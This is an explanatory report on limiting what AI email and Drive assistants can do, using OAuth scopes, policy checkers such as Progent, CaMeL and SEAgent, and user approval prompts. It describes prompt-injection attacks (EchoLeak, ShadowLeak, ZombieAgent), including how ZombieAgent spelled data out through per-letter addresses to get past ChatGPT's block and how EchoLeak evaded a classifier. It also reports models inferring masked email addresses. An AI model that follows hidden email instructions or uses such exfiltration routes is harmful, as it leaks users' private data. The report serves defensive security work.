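To request the least access, a developer has to know which available permission is the smallest. Xu found that for some tasks, no available permission is the smallest. Xu's data covered 23,852 methods in Google's public tables and 22,305 entries in Microsoft's table for Graph.

Xu ranked one permission as no broader than another only if the second allowed every operation the first did. For each task, Xu found the combinations of permissions that were sufficient, excluding any that allowed everything another sufficient combination did and more. If two or more remained, each allowed something the others didn't, so this method couldn't rank them.

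This happened in about 30% of Graph tasks, whether the application acted on its own or for a signed-in user with a work account. The rate for personal accounts was 33.3%, but there were only 24 such tasks. Xu attributes Google's much lower rate, about 3%, to its finer scopes within each service.

In one Graph task, an application needed to list and create OAuth permission grants. It could use Directory.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 355 endpoints (addresses in the programming interface that each accept a particular kind of request), or DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 11. At least one of the 11 is not among the 355, so neither permission contains the other. Microsoft's four-level privilege scale puts both at level 4, so it gives a developer no reason to choose the one with 11.

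Most developers would still prefer the permission with 11 endpoints. The choice is harder for managing application registrations, where one option reaches 243 endpoints, 153 of which change data, and another reaches 297, only 20 of which do. The better choice depends on whether the user worries more about exposure or unwanted changes.

Xu also asked six frontier AI models to choose the option with the least additional authority from lists that included unnecessarily broad permissions. The models avoided the overly broad options in 99.0% of decisions. In 22.1% of decisions, though, they chose an option when another was no riskier on any of Xu's four measures and less risky on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, the number that change data, the number of services reached, and access to administrative functions.

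Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, for example by grouping the methods for one resource, so the rates don't measure how often a real mail assistant faces such a choice. The smallest permission for archiving in Gmail is clear, but it still allows too much.

### MiniScope: choosing scopes for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and the services it uses. The agent starts with no access and submits a plan of the tool calls it wants to make. MiniScope calculates the scopes the plan requires and asks the user to approve any that are missing, once, for the session or permanently. It then checks each call and adds the user's real credential only if the approved scopes allow the call, without ever exposing the credential to the model.

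To choose the scopes, MiniScope solves a small optimization problem. Let *x*ᵥ be 1 if it selects scope *v* and 0 otherwise. MiniScope minimizes

Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

while ensuring that at least one selected scope permits each call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows.

MiniScope adds up the number of methods each scope allows, so it counts a method twice if two scopes allow it. This can occasionally lead it to choose a broader permission. As an invented example, suppose gmail.compose allows 10 methods, gmail.readonly 30, and gmail.modify 38, including all of those in the other two. A plan to draft a reply needs either the first two scopes or gmail.modify alone. MiniScope would choose gmail.modify because 38 is less than 40, even if the other two scopes together allowed only 35 different methods. Zhu and colleagues designed the system to accept other formulas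 for comparing scopes, so a developer could correct this.

A bigger problem for Drive is that MiniScope compares scopes by the methods they allow, not the files those methods apply to. Zhu and colleagues' own analysis of Google Calendar ranks a scope for reading only public events above one for reading events in general, because the first works with more methods. For the same reason, MiniScope's ranking may not reflect that drive.file is much safer than full Drive access. Xu's method has the same limitation.

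Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope with requests generated by a language model for ten real applications, including Gmail, Google Drive and Outlook. When they asked language models to choose the scopes directly, the proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer in 70–83% of cases and the open-source models in 20–34%. MiniScope made requests take 1–6% longer. Asking a model to choose the scopes was much slower and cost about $0.063 more per request in the test that used several applications.

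The researchers simulated three months of Gmail requests to estimate how often people would have to approve permissions. The confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. No real users took part, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would read the prompts.

The researchers also used MiniScope's solver to check connectors in ChatGPT and Claude, and found six that requested more access than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. Claude's Gmail connector requested no excess access when tested, but it has changed since then.

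MiniScope stores the user's real credentials itself, so it can limit what an agent does without changing the permissions Google has granted. Those stored credentials are valuable to a thief, as Salesloft's stored tokens were.

### PAuth: authorizing a task instead of a scope

In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replace the scope with the user's request. Their system, PAuth, sends the signed text of the request to each service involved. Each service then independently determines which calls the request implies.

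Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase account. A language model on Chase's server translates the request into code in a restricted form of Python. Ordinary software then extracts a slice, the part of the code that determines the payment. Here, the slice requires that the payment go to the user's Citi account and equal a quarter of the Citi balance.

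When the agent asks Citi for the balance, Citi returns $400 in a signed record called an envelope. The agent passes the envelope to Chase, which checks Citi's signature and calculates that the payment should be $100. If the agent tries to pay $101, or to pay someone else, Chase asks the user whether to allow it. A fixed OAuth scope can't set this limit because nobody knows the amount in advance.

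The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, Slack, travel, office work and shopping. They also made 634 calls that the tasks didn't justify, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition, and PAuth stopped them all. With the original wording of the requests, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without extra prompts. All 100 did after the researchers filled in missing details.

When PAuth "blocks" a call, it asks the user about it, and the call can still go ahead if the user approves. The researchers constructed the bad calls themselves, so the test doesn't show how PAuth would withstand attackers who study it and adapt. The language model's work cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, and each service has to pay this separately.

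PAuth relies on a clear request, a user who reviews it carefully and a correct translation by the server's model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects that it can be unclear how to divide a task into slices, and that a manipulated prompt could include more than the user intended. It also argues that tests of such systems should measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped. By that standard, the 29 requests that needed extra approval as originally worded also matter.

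The example routine would probably prompt the user many times. PAuth treats anything a language model produces as unpredictable, so Gmail couldn't confirm in advance which messages count as newsletters or what a draft reply should contain. Filing invoices suits PAuth better once the user has identified the messages, because Gmail could sign each attachment and Drive could check that the assistant had saved it unchanged in the right folder.

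Adoption is another obstacle, because Google and Microsoft would have to change their services, or someone would have to run a trusted intermediary that held the user's OAuth tokens. Each service would also receive the full text of the request, including parts meant for other services. A bank asked to make a payment might also receive what the user wanted to tell a colleague.

### Misuse within the right scope

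Zhu and colleagues illustrate MiniScope with an email containing an instruction for the assistant to delete the message after replying. Permanent deletion requires full Gmail access, so MiniScope prompts the user for approval, which the user can refuse. An instruction to archive a fraud warning from the user's bank would not have triggered a prompt, because the assistant in the example already has the gmail.modify scope, which allows archiving. Zhu and colleagues say that MiniScope doesn't protect against such misuse within an approved scope.

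Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, give an example that doesn't require an attacker. An agent has to summarize one engineering project, but its credential lets it read several. If it reads the wrong project, the server still treats the request as valid.

Even drive.file leaves some risk. A hostile email could contain instructions to change the bank details in an invoice the assistant filed last month, and Drive would accept the edit because the assistant had created the file. A token that expired after ten minutes wouldn't prevent this, because the assistant would read the email and edit the invoice in the same run.

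## Is a read-only assistant safe?

A read-only assistant can't change last month's invoice or archive a fraud warning, even if a hostile email tricks it into trying, but it can still disclose anything it can read. In 2025, researchers showed that a single email could make ChatGPT or Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a user's data, and neither attack had to change anything in the mailbox. The safety of a read-only assistant therefore depends mostly on whether an attacker can get data out through it.

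### What the example assistant could still do

With gmail.readonly and no access to Drive, the example assistant could do the first part of each morning task.

| Task | With read access only | What needs write access |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletters | Find them and propose a label for each | Applying the labels and archiving |
| Replies to two colleagues | Summarize the messages and suggest replies in the chat | Saving the replies as drafts in Gmail |
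| Invoices | Find the attachments and list senders and amounts | Saving the files in the Drive folder |

The user would have to finish each job. This could be quick for newsletters, because the assistant could suggest a Gmail search for their senders and the user could archive all the results at once. The user would also have a chance to spot the accountant's email in the results before archiving them. But the inbox would still be full when the user sat down, which would defeat much of the purpose of a scheduled routine.

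The assistant doesn't need the same level of access to every service. With gmail.readonly and drive.file, it could keep filing invoices on its own without being able to change any mail. If it also controls the logged-in Gmail tab, though, it could still change mail there.

### Draft-only access

Draft-only access is a middle option in which the assistant writes replies and the user sends them. Every Gmail scope that allows drafting also allows sending, so only the connector can enforce this limit, and its tools can change.

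*Gmail MCP Server*, a guide from Drag, which sells shared inboxes, presented Google's connector as a safe design because it could draft emails but not send them. Google has since added a tool for sending.

Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending mail, but permission to draft also allows deletion. For work and school accounts, *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* also covers mail that others have shared with the user, according to an online list of Microsoft's permissions. An assistant with it could therefore delete messages from a colleague's shared mailbox. In *Mail.Write permission granularity*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, poiuytrez (2021) asked for a permission that would only let an application create messages, and pointed to Google's gmail.insert as an example.

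gmail.insert lets an application add messages to the mailbox without sending them. Together with gmail.readonly, it would let the example assistant leave suggested replies in the user's own inbox. The user would have to copy each one into a real reply, which is clumsy, but the token couldn't send anything.

Even a message that only the user receives can leak data. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message could load an image from an outside server, and the image's address could contain a download link for one of the user's OneDrive files. A draft or an inserted message might have the same problem if the mail program loads its images, so plain text is safer.

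### Two leaks that needed only reading

The EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's mail and files. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could steal data by sending one email. Once Copilot had read the email, the attacker could obtain anything in Copilot's context, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

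EchoLeak sent private data to the attacker in a web address. In the common form of this attack, the model puts the data into the address of a link, and the attacker's server records it when the user clicks, as Willison describes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). EchoLeak used an image instead, so the user didn't have to click. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) explains that the image's address began with a Microsoft Teams site that the company trusted, and that site forwarded the request to the attacker. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* adds that the attack also evaded Microsoft's prompt injection classifier and its link removal.

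Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so users had nothing to install. Microsoft said no attacker had accessed sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

ShadowLeak was an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could browse the web and read the user's connected accounts. Radware, a security company, tested the attack with Gmail. When the user asked for a summary of the day's email, the agent followed hidden instructions in one of the messages. It collected names, addresses and other details from the mailbox, added them to a web address and opened it. According to Radware, the same method could expose any other source connected to ChatGPT.

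With a simple instruction and a plain web address, the attack worked about half the time. Radware says urgent wording and an official-looking address improved the results considerably, but gives no figure for that version.

In EchoLeak, the image loaded on the user's side, so the company had some traffic to inspect. In ShadowLeak, the request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company would not have seen it even if it filtered every connection from its own network. OpenAI could prevent the flaw. Radware, which was preparing to sell a product for protecting agents, calls it "impossible to prevent", which may be fair for the customer.

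Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025 and learned on 3 September that OpenAI had fixed it. According to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*, ChatGPT now refuses to add data to web addresses. Radware soon got around this rule with an attack it called ZombieAgent. The attacker prepared a separate address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the data by opening the matching addresses in order. A six-digit sign-in code takes six requests. The attack could reach Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware reported it in September, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December.

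A read-only Gmail token would not have stopped ShadowLeak or prevented Zenity's researchers from intercepting the sign-in codes for the user's other accounts.

### Two tests for an assistant

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together expose an agent to this kind of theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can then place instructions in that content and have the agent collect the data and send it to them.

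An inbox alone meets the first two conditions, because it contains the user's private correspondence and anyone can add to it. The test for a mail assistant therefore depends on the third condition. Sending email obviously meets it, and Willison also counts any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link. Sharing a Drive file meets it too, as does saving a file in a folder that the user already shares with someone outside. The example's invoice folder could be such a folder if an outside bookkeeper has access.

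Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's test. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes state or communicates externally.

If a task requires all three, the agent must not work autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check. The main difference from Willison's test is the "changes state" condition, which covers damage as well as theft. The email that made Comet move Drive files to the trash didn't require communication with the attacker, so an assistant could avoid the lethal trifecta and still be open to that attack.

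The two tests give different results for some versions of the example assistant:

| Version of the example | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Full routine with gmail.modify and drive.file | Complete, because the token can send mail | All three properties |
| Labels and archives only; software outside the model blocks sending and web access | Incomplete | All three, because archiving changes the mailbox |
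| Read-only, but can open web pages | Complete | All three |
| Read-only, no web access, plain-text summaries without links | Incomplete | Two |

Only the last version passes both tests. The third would be easy to mistake for it because Google's consent screen would look the same for both.

Read literally, Meta's rule requires supervision for the whole morning routine in the second row, because archiving a newsletter counts as a change of state even though it is easy to undo. A developer could reasonably treat archiving as less serious than sending, since Meta's stated aim is to prevent the most severe consequences.

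Meta uses an email bot as its example and suggests three ways to restrict it, each removing one property. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, which would suit the replies to the two colleagues but not the newsletters. It would also need a reliable way to identify senders, because the email in the Comet attack looked like a colleague's note. Alternatively, the bot could read everything but send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person had checked the draft. The third option, a bot without access to sensitive data, isn't much use for sorting a real inbox.

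Passing either test doesn't make the assistant's answers reliable. Meta says its rule doesn't address an agent's mistakes or misinformation in its response. A hostile email could still lead the read-only assistant to leave a bank's warning out of a summary or give the wrong account number for an invoice. A user who then paid the invoice could lose a considerable sum, even though the assistant had only read mail and written text.

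### Do these rules forbid the most useful assistants?

Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people don't yet appreciate how much the trifecta restricts what agents can do. Customer emails and supplier documents are untrusted inputs, but a business wants an agent to read them alongside its own records and then act. Meta concedes that its rule fits some sought-after uses badly, such as background processes that can't easily stop for a person's approval. The example assistant's morning run is such a process.

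One reply is to separate reading from acting, and Radware recommends giving them different scopes and service accounts. In the example, a reading agent with gmail.readonly could examine new mail and produce a list of message identifiers, each with a label from a fixed set, but it could not change or send anything. A second program with gmail.modify would apply the labels and archive the messages without receiving any of their untrusted text.

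The separation works only if the reader can't pass free text to a writer that is a language model. Otherwise, a summary of a newsletter might include the newsletter's hidden instructions. If the reader passes only identifiers and fixed labels, and ordinary code checks them, a malicious newsletter could at worst cause the writer to mislabel messages or archive the wrong ones. Replies are harder to handle this way because a draft is free text. Some systems instead track where each piece of data came from and restrict its later use.

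Another option is to leave the assistant's read access unchanged and restrict where it can send data. Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest condition to remove without making the assistant much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which was rolling out to personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound requests with fixed rules rather than another model's judgment. It doesn't stop hostile text from affecting an answer, and OpenAI's security chief said it wasn't meant for everyone because it reduces what ChatGPT can do. Willison infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

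Fixed rules can have gaps too. Claude's web-fetching tool could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul used a site of nested links to make Claude spell out a user's name, home city and employer, much as ZombieAgent had done with ChatGPT. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links.

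A site belongs on an assistant's list of allowed sites only if no outsider can read what arrives there. Claude Cowork permitted connections to Anthropic's own servers, and the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make Cowork upload the user's files to the attacker's account there. Salesforce's list for its AgentForce assistant still included an expired web domain, which researchers registered. Gmail doesn't meet this condition if the assistant can send mail, so the list would also have to limit recipients, for example to the two colleagues.

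A third answer, from Anthropic, is that better detection could make the restrictions unnecessary. In a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 injection attempts failed against its coding agent, Claude Code, running in automatic mode with three recent models. One of the agent's developers said the announcement should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like to believe that claim but wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that any such mode could catch a harmful program disguised as an ordinary software package.

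The result is strong, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the attempts were independent, no successes in 720 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, an assistant that received 18 hostile emails a year would have about a 7% chance of obeying at least one. The attempts also drew on only 72 scenarios, so they weren't fully independent, and the agent tested writes software rather than sorting mail.

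## Can rules outside the model hold the assistant to its task?

Rules outside the model can hold an assistant to a routine as regular as the example assistant's, provided that someone can write down what it may do and that every action is checked against those rules. Ordinary code compares each tool call the model proposes with the rules and sends only permitted calls to Google. A hostile email may still deceive the model, but the model can't exceed the rules. Researchers have built several such systems, which stopped most or all of the attacks in tests but often kept the assistant from finishing its tasks. Such rules work less well when nobody knows what a task requires until the assistant has read the mail.

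### A policy for the morning routine

The developer of the example assistant could put the check between the model and its connectors. An invented policy, in simplified notation, might look like this:

```
Block every call that no rule below allows.

ALLOW  search and read mail
ALLOW  add label        if the label is "Newsletters"
                        and the sender is on the newsletter list
ALLOW  archive thread   if the sender is on the newsletter list
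                        at most 40 per run
ALLOW  create draft     if the only recipients are
                        ana@work.example and ben@work.example
ALLOW  save attachment  if the folder is "Invoices"
                        at most 10 per run

Newsletter list: news@shop.example, digest@paper.example
```

No rule allows the assistant to send or trash mail, so the code blocks both, even though the gmail.modify scope permits them.

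Some of these rules are harder to enforce than they look. A call to archive a thread contains the thread's identifier but not its sender, so the code has to get the sender from Google instead of relying on the model. The code also has to keep the count itself.

A stranger could send an email that looks like a colleague's request to tidy the Drive. This kind of email made Comet trash Drive files.

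1. The model proposes a search for new mail. The policy allows this, so the code passes the call to Google.
2. The results include the note, and the model mistakes it for one of the user's tasks.
3. The model proposes to list the files in the Drive. No rule covers this, so the code blocks the call and returns an error.
4. The model proposes to trash an invoice it has just saved. The code blocks this too, although the drive.file token would allow it.
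5. The model tries to archive the note. Its sender isn't on the newsletter list, so the note stays in the inbox, where the user can see it.
6. The model returns to the newsletters, and the code lets it archive those from the two listed senders.

The files are safe even though the model never recognized the attack.

### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that works much like this policy. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as the recipient of a message. The code applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns an error with a reminder of the original task by default, but it can instead stop the agent or ask the user. The conditions apply to one call at a time, so the limit of 40 threads would need additional code.

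Writing a policy by hand for every request would be tedious, so Progent has a language model write it from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy didn't. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all be true at once, makes this comparison. If the new policy allows anything more, it needs approval from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

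Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with attacks hidden in the data. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. These figures are dated because GPT-4o, a 2024 model, both ran the agent and wrote the policies. With Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, as the agent, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

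In the main test, Progent approved every policy expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies instead, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have few decisions to make.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads emails and other untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from, so a rule can, for example, stop the assistant from sending a file to an address that came from an email.

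If the second model sorts the newsletters, a hostile message could still cause a wrong classification, but it couldn't add a step that trashes files.

Designs like this, known as plan-then-execute, fix the steps in advance, but an attacker may still be able to change the details of a step. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), Ji, Wu and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated smart home. The owner asked CaMeL to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. The attacker had added text to the message that substituted another ID, so CaMeL followed the right plan but gave the wrong person access. A rule against using IDs from messages would have stopped the attack, but it would also have prevented CaMeL from giving the daughter access.

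Planning in advance also requires developers to describe the format of each tool's output beforehand, because the program has to process that output before the model has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a modest, one-time job.

Small models have more trouble writing a working program. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared several defences on 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. On one model, CaMeL's programs failed to run in 68% of attempts. The table gives averages over all 15 models on AgentDojo. Tokens are short pieces of text, and their number largely determines the cost of running a model.

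| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL did better with some of the more capable models. On Gemma-4-12B, it completed 55.5% of tasks under attack, compared with 63.4% for the undefended agent. A commercial assistant with a much larger model might have a smaller drop in task completion than the averages suggest.

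CapLite, the researchers' own design, makes the model commit to at most ten tool calls before it reads any outside data. Code then permits a change only if the user specified every recipient, amount, file or other target in the request, or confirms the change. This explains why no attack succeeded, but it would work poorly for the example assistant. "Archive my newsletters" doesn't identify any threads, so CapLite would probably stop at the first newsletter and ask the user to confirm archiving it.

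### SEAgent: tracking where information has been

Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that the agents can't change. The administrator labels each tool according to what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. SEAgent records how information moves between tools and agents during a task, and blocks a call if the path leading to it matches a forbidden pattern.

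For example, one rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change after the agent has received unfiltered content from outside. Another stops the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum that the user's request requires, which covers more than hostile emails. In one of their cases, a web-browsing agent from an untrusted developer told a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door, making the lock agent a confused deputy. SEAgent blocked the call because the path began with an unverified agent. SEAgent's rules also cover poisoned reference databases, and it keeps a separate memory for each user to protect against instructions from other users.

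On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.1% to zero. The results for completed work come from a different benchmark, API-Bank. In one version of the test, SEAgent was about as accurate as an unprotected agent but wrongly blocked about 5% of tasks that needed three or more tools, including one that involved looking something up on Wikipedia before recording health data. In another version, which used SEAgent's memory component, accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%, and single-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8. The rule checks took only a few thousandths of a second in a separate test with several agents.

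The Wikipedia problem would affect the example assistant every morning, because its routine is to read outside mail and then change something. If the administrator labelled archiving as moderately sensitive, SEAgent would block it once the assistant had read an email. If the label were "low", this rule would let the assistant archive anything. The administrator would need a more specific rule, such as one that checks the sender.

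### Checking what comes back

Most of these rules determine whether a call may go ahead. Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda also check what the service returns before it reaches the model. Their code runs between the agent and the service and can remove records or mask text. It is "out of band" because the agent can't read or change its rules. The data's owner sets the widest permission any agent can have, and each agent's developer can only narrow it.

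For a mailbox, such a boundary could hide sign-in codes and password-reset links, which Zenity's researchers used to get into other accounts. But it would have to detect them in ordinary text, and the researchers promise only a best effort at doing so.

They tested the system in August 2026 on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two workplace tools for tracking tasks and support requests. All four models dated from 2025 or later, and every agent in the main comparison had data-handling rules in its prompt. A run counted as a failure if protected data reached the model or its answer, or if a prohibited change went through.

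| Result | Rules in the prompt only | With the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Failures when an attacker adapted to the replies | 74.9% | 0.9% |
| Tasks completed | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Permitted work completed without a leak | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Some of the drop in completed tasks was intentional, because 10 of the 71 tasks required something the policy prohibited and two more needed outside approval. Only five tasks should have passed through unchanged, too few to show how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work. The check needed no extra model calls, but the researchers didn't establish how much delay it added.

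Hiding data didn't always keep it secret. In four runs, the model worked out a hidden email address from the person's name and the organization's usual format. In another, it searched the hidden addresses for particular names and reported how many matches it found. A mail connector that masked text but still let the model search it could leak information in the same way.

### Who should write the policy?

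The example routine changes little from day to day, so its developer could write the policy once and let the user fill in the names. But with a fixed newsletter list, the assistant could archive little that an ordinary Gmail filter couldn't.

The user could instead list senders whose mail the assistant must never archive, such as the bank and the accountant. The assistant could then archive newsletters from new senders, but a hostile email could make it archive mail from anyone the user forgot to list, so the limit of 40 messages a day would matter more under this policy.

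People also make mistakes when they write rules. One of SEAgent's published sample rules misspells the label "integrity" as "integrality". This may be only a misprint, but SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, so a misspelled rule could leave a gap without anyone noticing. Under Progent, a misspelled "allow" rule would more likely block legitimate work, which the user would notice.

A general assistant receives too many different requests for anyone to write each policy by hand. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's automatic updates still depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver partly addresses this problem, because a manipulated model can't expand the policy without the user's approval. But it doesn't help if the first policy is too broad or the user approves every expansion.

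Policies written by the agent's own model let at least one attack through on 14 of the 15 models tested by Xu and colleagues. The policies also blocked 25% to 77% of the changes the agents attempted while under attack. Within the Qwen3 family, the larger models were easier to mislead and their policies didn't make up for it, so attack success under Progent rose from 3.0% with the smallest model to 14.2% with the largest.

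*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the defences on commercial models with attacks that adapted to earlier results. On GPT-4o-mini, another 2024 model, 7.7% of attacks succeeded against Progent, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped all the fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones.

Across the five models tested, some of them from 2025 and 2026, Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by up to seven percentage points. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the models it lowered the completion rate more than any other defence. The choice between them therefore depends partly on how many unfinished tasks the user will accept.

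### When the instructions arrive by email

Sometimes the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in an email. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's email. Progent's first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice wants a summary of recent mail posted to Slack, so the model proposes adding permission to read the mail and post the summary. The solver identifies this as an expansion of the policy, and Progent asks for approval.

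One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. If the model then proposes permission to send email, the solver identifies this as another expansion. The solver can't tell that the first request was legitimate and the second wasn't, because both came from email and both added permissions. If Progent refused all expansions, the agent couldn't finish Alice's task, but if it approved them all, the attacker could get the inbox. A person who knows what Alice wanted has to decide which expansions to approve.

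Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended tasks were the most vulnerable. When the user left the choice of action to outside content, 87.5% of fixed attacks succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, compared with 43.3% when the request specified everything. Progent kept attack success at or below 11% for both kinds of task. On many open-ended tasks, however, its policy included only tools for reading, which also prevented the agent from making any changes the user wanted.

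CaMeL avoids the problem by planning before it reads, so neither Alice nor an attacker can add a step. A fixed plan therefore doesn't work well for the request in the Comet test, which was to complete all recent organization tasks. The user would be safer reading the colleague's note and telling the assistant exactly which files to move.

### Harm within the rules

The example policy prevents some misuse that Google's scopes allow, such as editing an old invoice or archiving a fraud warning from the bank.

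But a stranger could send a fake invoice, and the policy would let the assistant save it in the correct folder. The user might later pay it, trusting that the assistant files only genuine invoices. A hostile email could also put false information into a draft to Ana, because the policy checks the draft's recipient but not whether its contents are true, and CapLite doesn't restrict message text either.

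Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that use only the actions a task requires. Their AgentDojo tests exclude two such attacks, in which the attacker steered the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Their 1.0% figure therefore doesn't measure this kind of harm. Progent also doesn't protect the assistant's written answers.

### When the check sees only clicks

A call to archive a thread names the operation and the thread, so code can check both against a rule. In the logged-in Gmail tab, the same action is only a click at a point on the screen. Shi and colleagues say that Progent doesn't work for agents that click in a browser, but suggest that future policies could limit clicks to certain regions of the screen. To prevent deletion in Gmail, such a policy would have to exclude the Delete button wherever it appeared and restrict keyboard shortcuts.

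*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work from screenshots. One model writes the whole plan from the user's request, including what to do if the screen differs from the expected one. A second model examines the screenshots, and a verifier stops the run if it detects an attack. A hostile page can't add a step to the plan, but the agent still relies on a model to find the right button, which is less certain than reading an operation's name in a tool call.

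A policy for the Gmail and Drive connectors, like an OAuth scope, doesn't restrict what the assistant does in a Gmail or Drive tab. Users can add Progent to an existing agent by routing the agent's connector calls through a separate program, but that program can't check the agent's built-in tools, which in a browser extension probably include the one that clicks. Millstone and colleagues' guarantees likewise apply only if every relevant call passes through the boundary. The developer would therefore have to keep the example assistant out of the Gmail and Drive tabs to hold it to its policy.

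## Does asking the user before each action work?

Asking the user before every change works badly, but asking only before the few actions they can't undo works better. In studies from 2026, people approved many actions that were dangerous or that they hadn't asked for, though they approved fewer when the prompt showed what the action would do. Developers therefore have to choose which actions need a prompt and find another safeguard for the rest.

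### Which actions can the user take back?

The table gives Google's and Microsoft's long-standing default periods. Administrators of work accounts can set different ones, so it is worth checking a limit before relying on it.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | For how long? | Who else does it affect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a message | Yes | No limit | Nobody |
| Archive a message | Yes | No limit | A sender waiting for an answer |
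| Trash a message or file | Yes, from the trash | Gmail, Drive and personal OneDrive: 30 days; OneDrive for work: 93 days | People who use a shared file |
| Delete permanently | Rarely in a personal Google account | Google work accounts: about 25 days, through an administrator; mail in Microsoft work accounts: 14 days | People who use a shared file |
| Send a message | Only by cancelling it at once | Gmail: up to 30 seconds; Outlook on the web: up to 10 seconds | Every recipient |
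| Forward a message | Only by cancelling it at once | As for sending | The recipient, and anyone whose information the message contains |
| Create a forwarding filter | The filter, but not the mail it has already forwarded | Until the first message goes out | Everyone who writes to the user |
| Share a file | The access, but not copies | Until someone opens or downloads it | Anyone whose information the file contains |
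| Overwrite a file | Usually, from an earlier version | Drive: 30 days or 100 versions for PDFs and other uploads, often longer for Google Docs | People who rely on the file |
| Move files in bulk | Yes, with a record of where they were | No limit | People who gain or lose access through the new folder |

Sending and sharing can easily be worse than deleting. The user has a month to recover an invoice that the example assistant trashes, but if the assistant emails it to the wrong person, the user has at most 30 seconds to click Undo Send, which doesn't help during an unattended morning run. Undo Send is a feature of Gmail's own apps, so a connector that sends mail through the API has to add its own delay.

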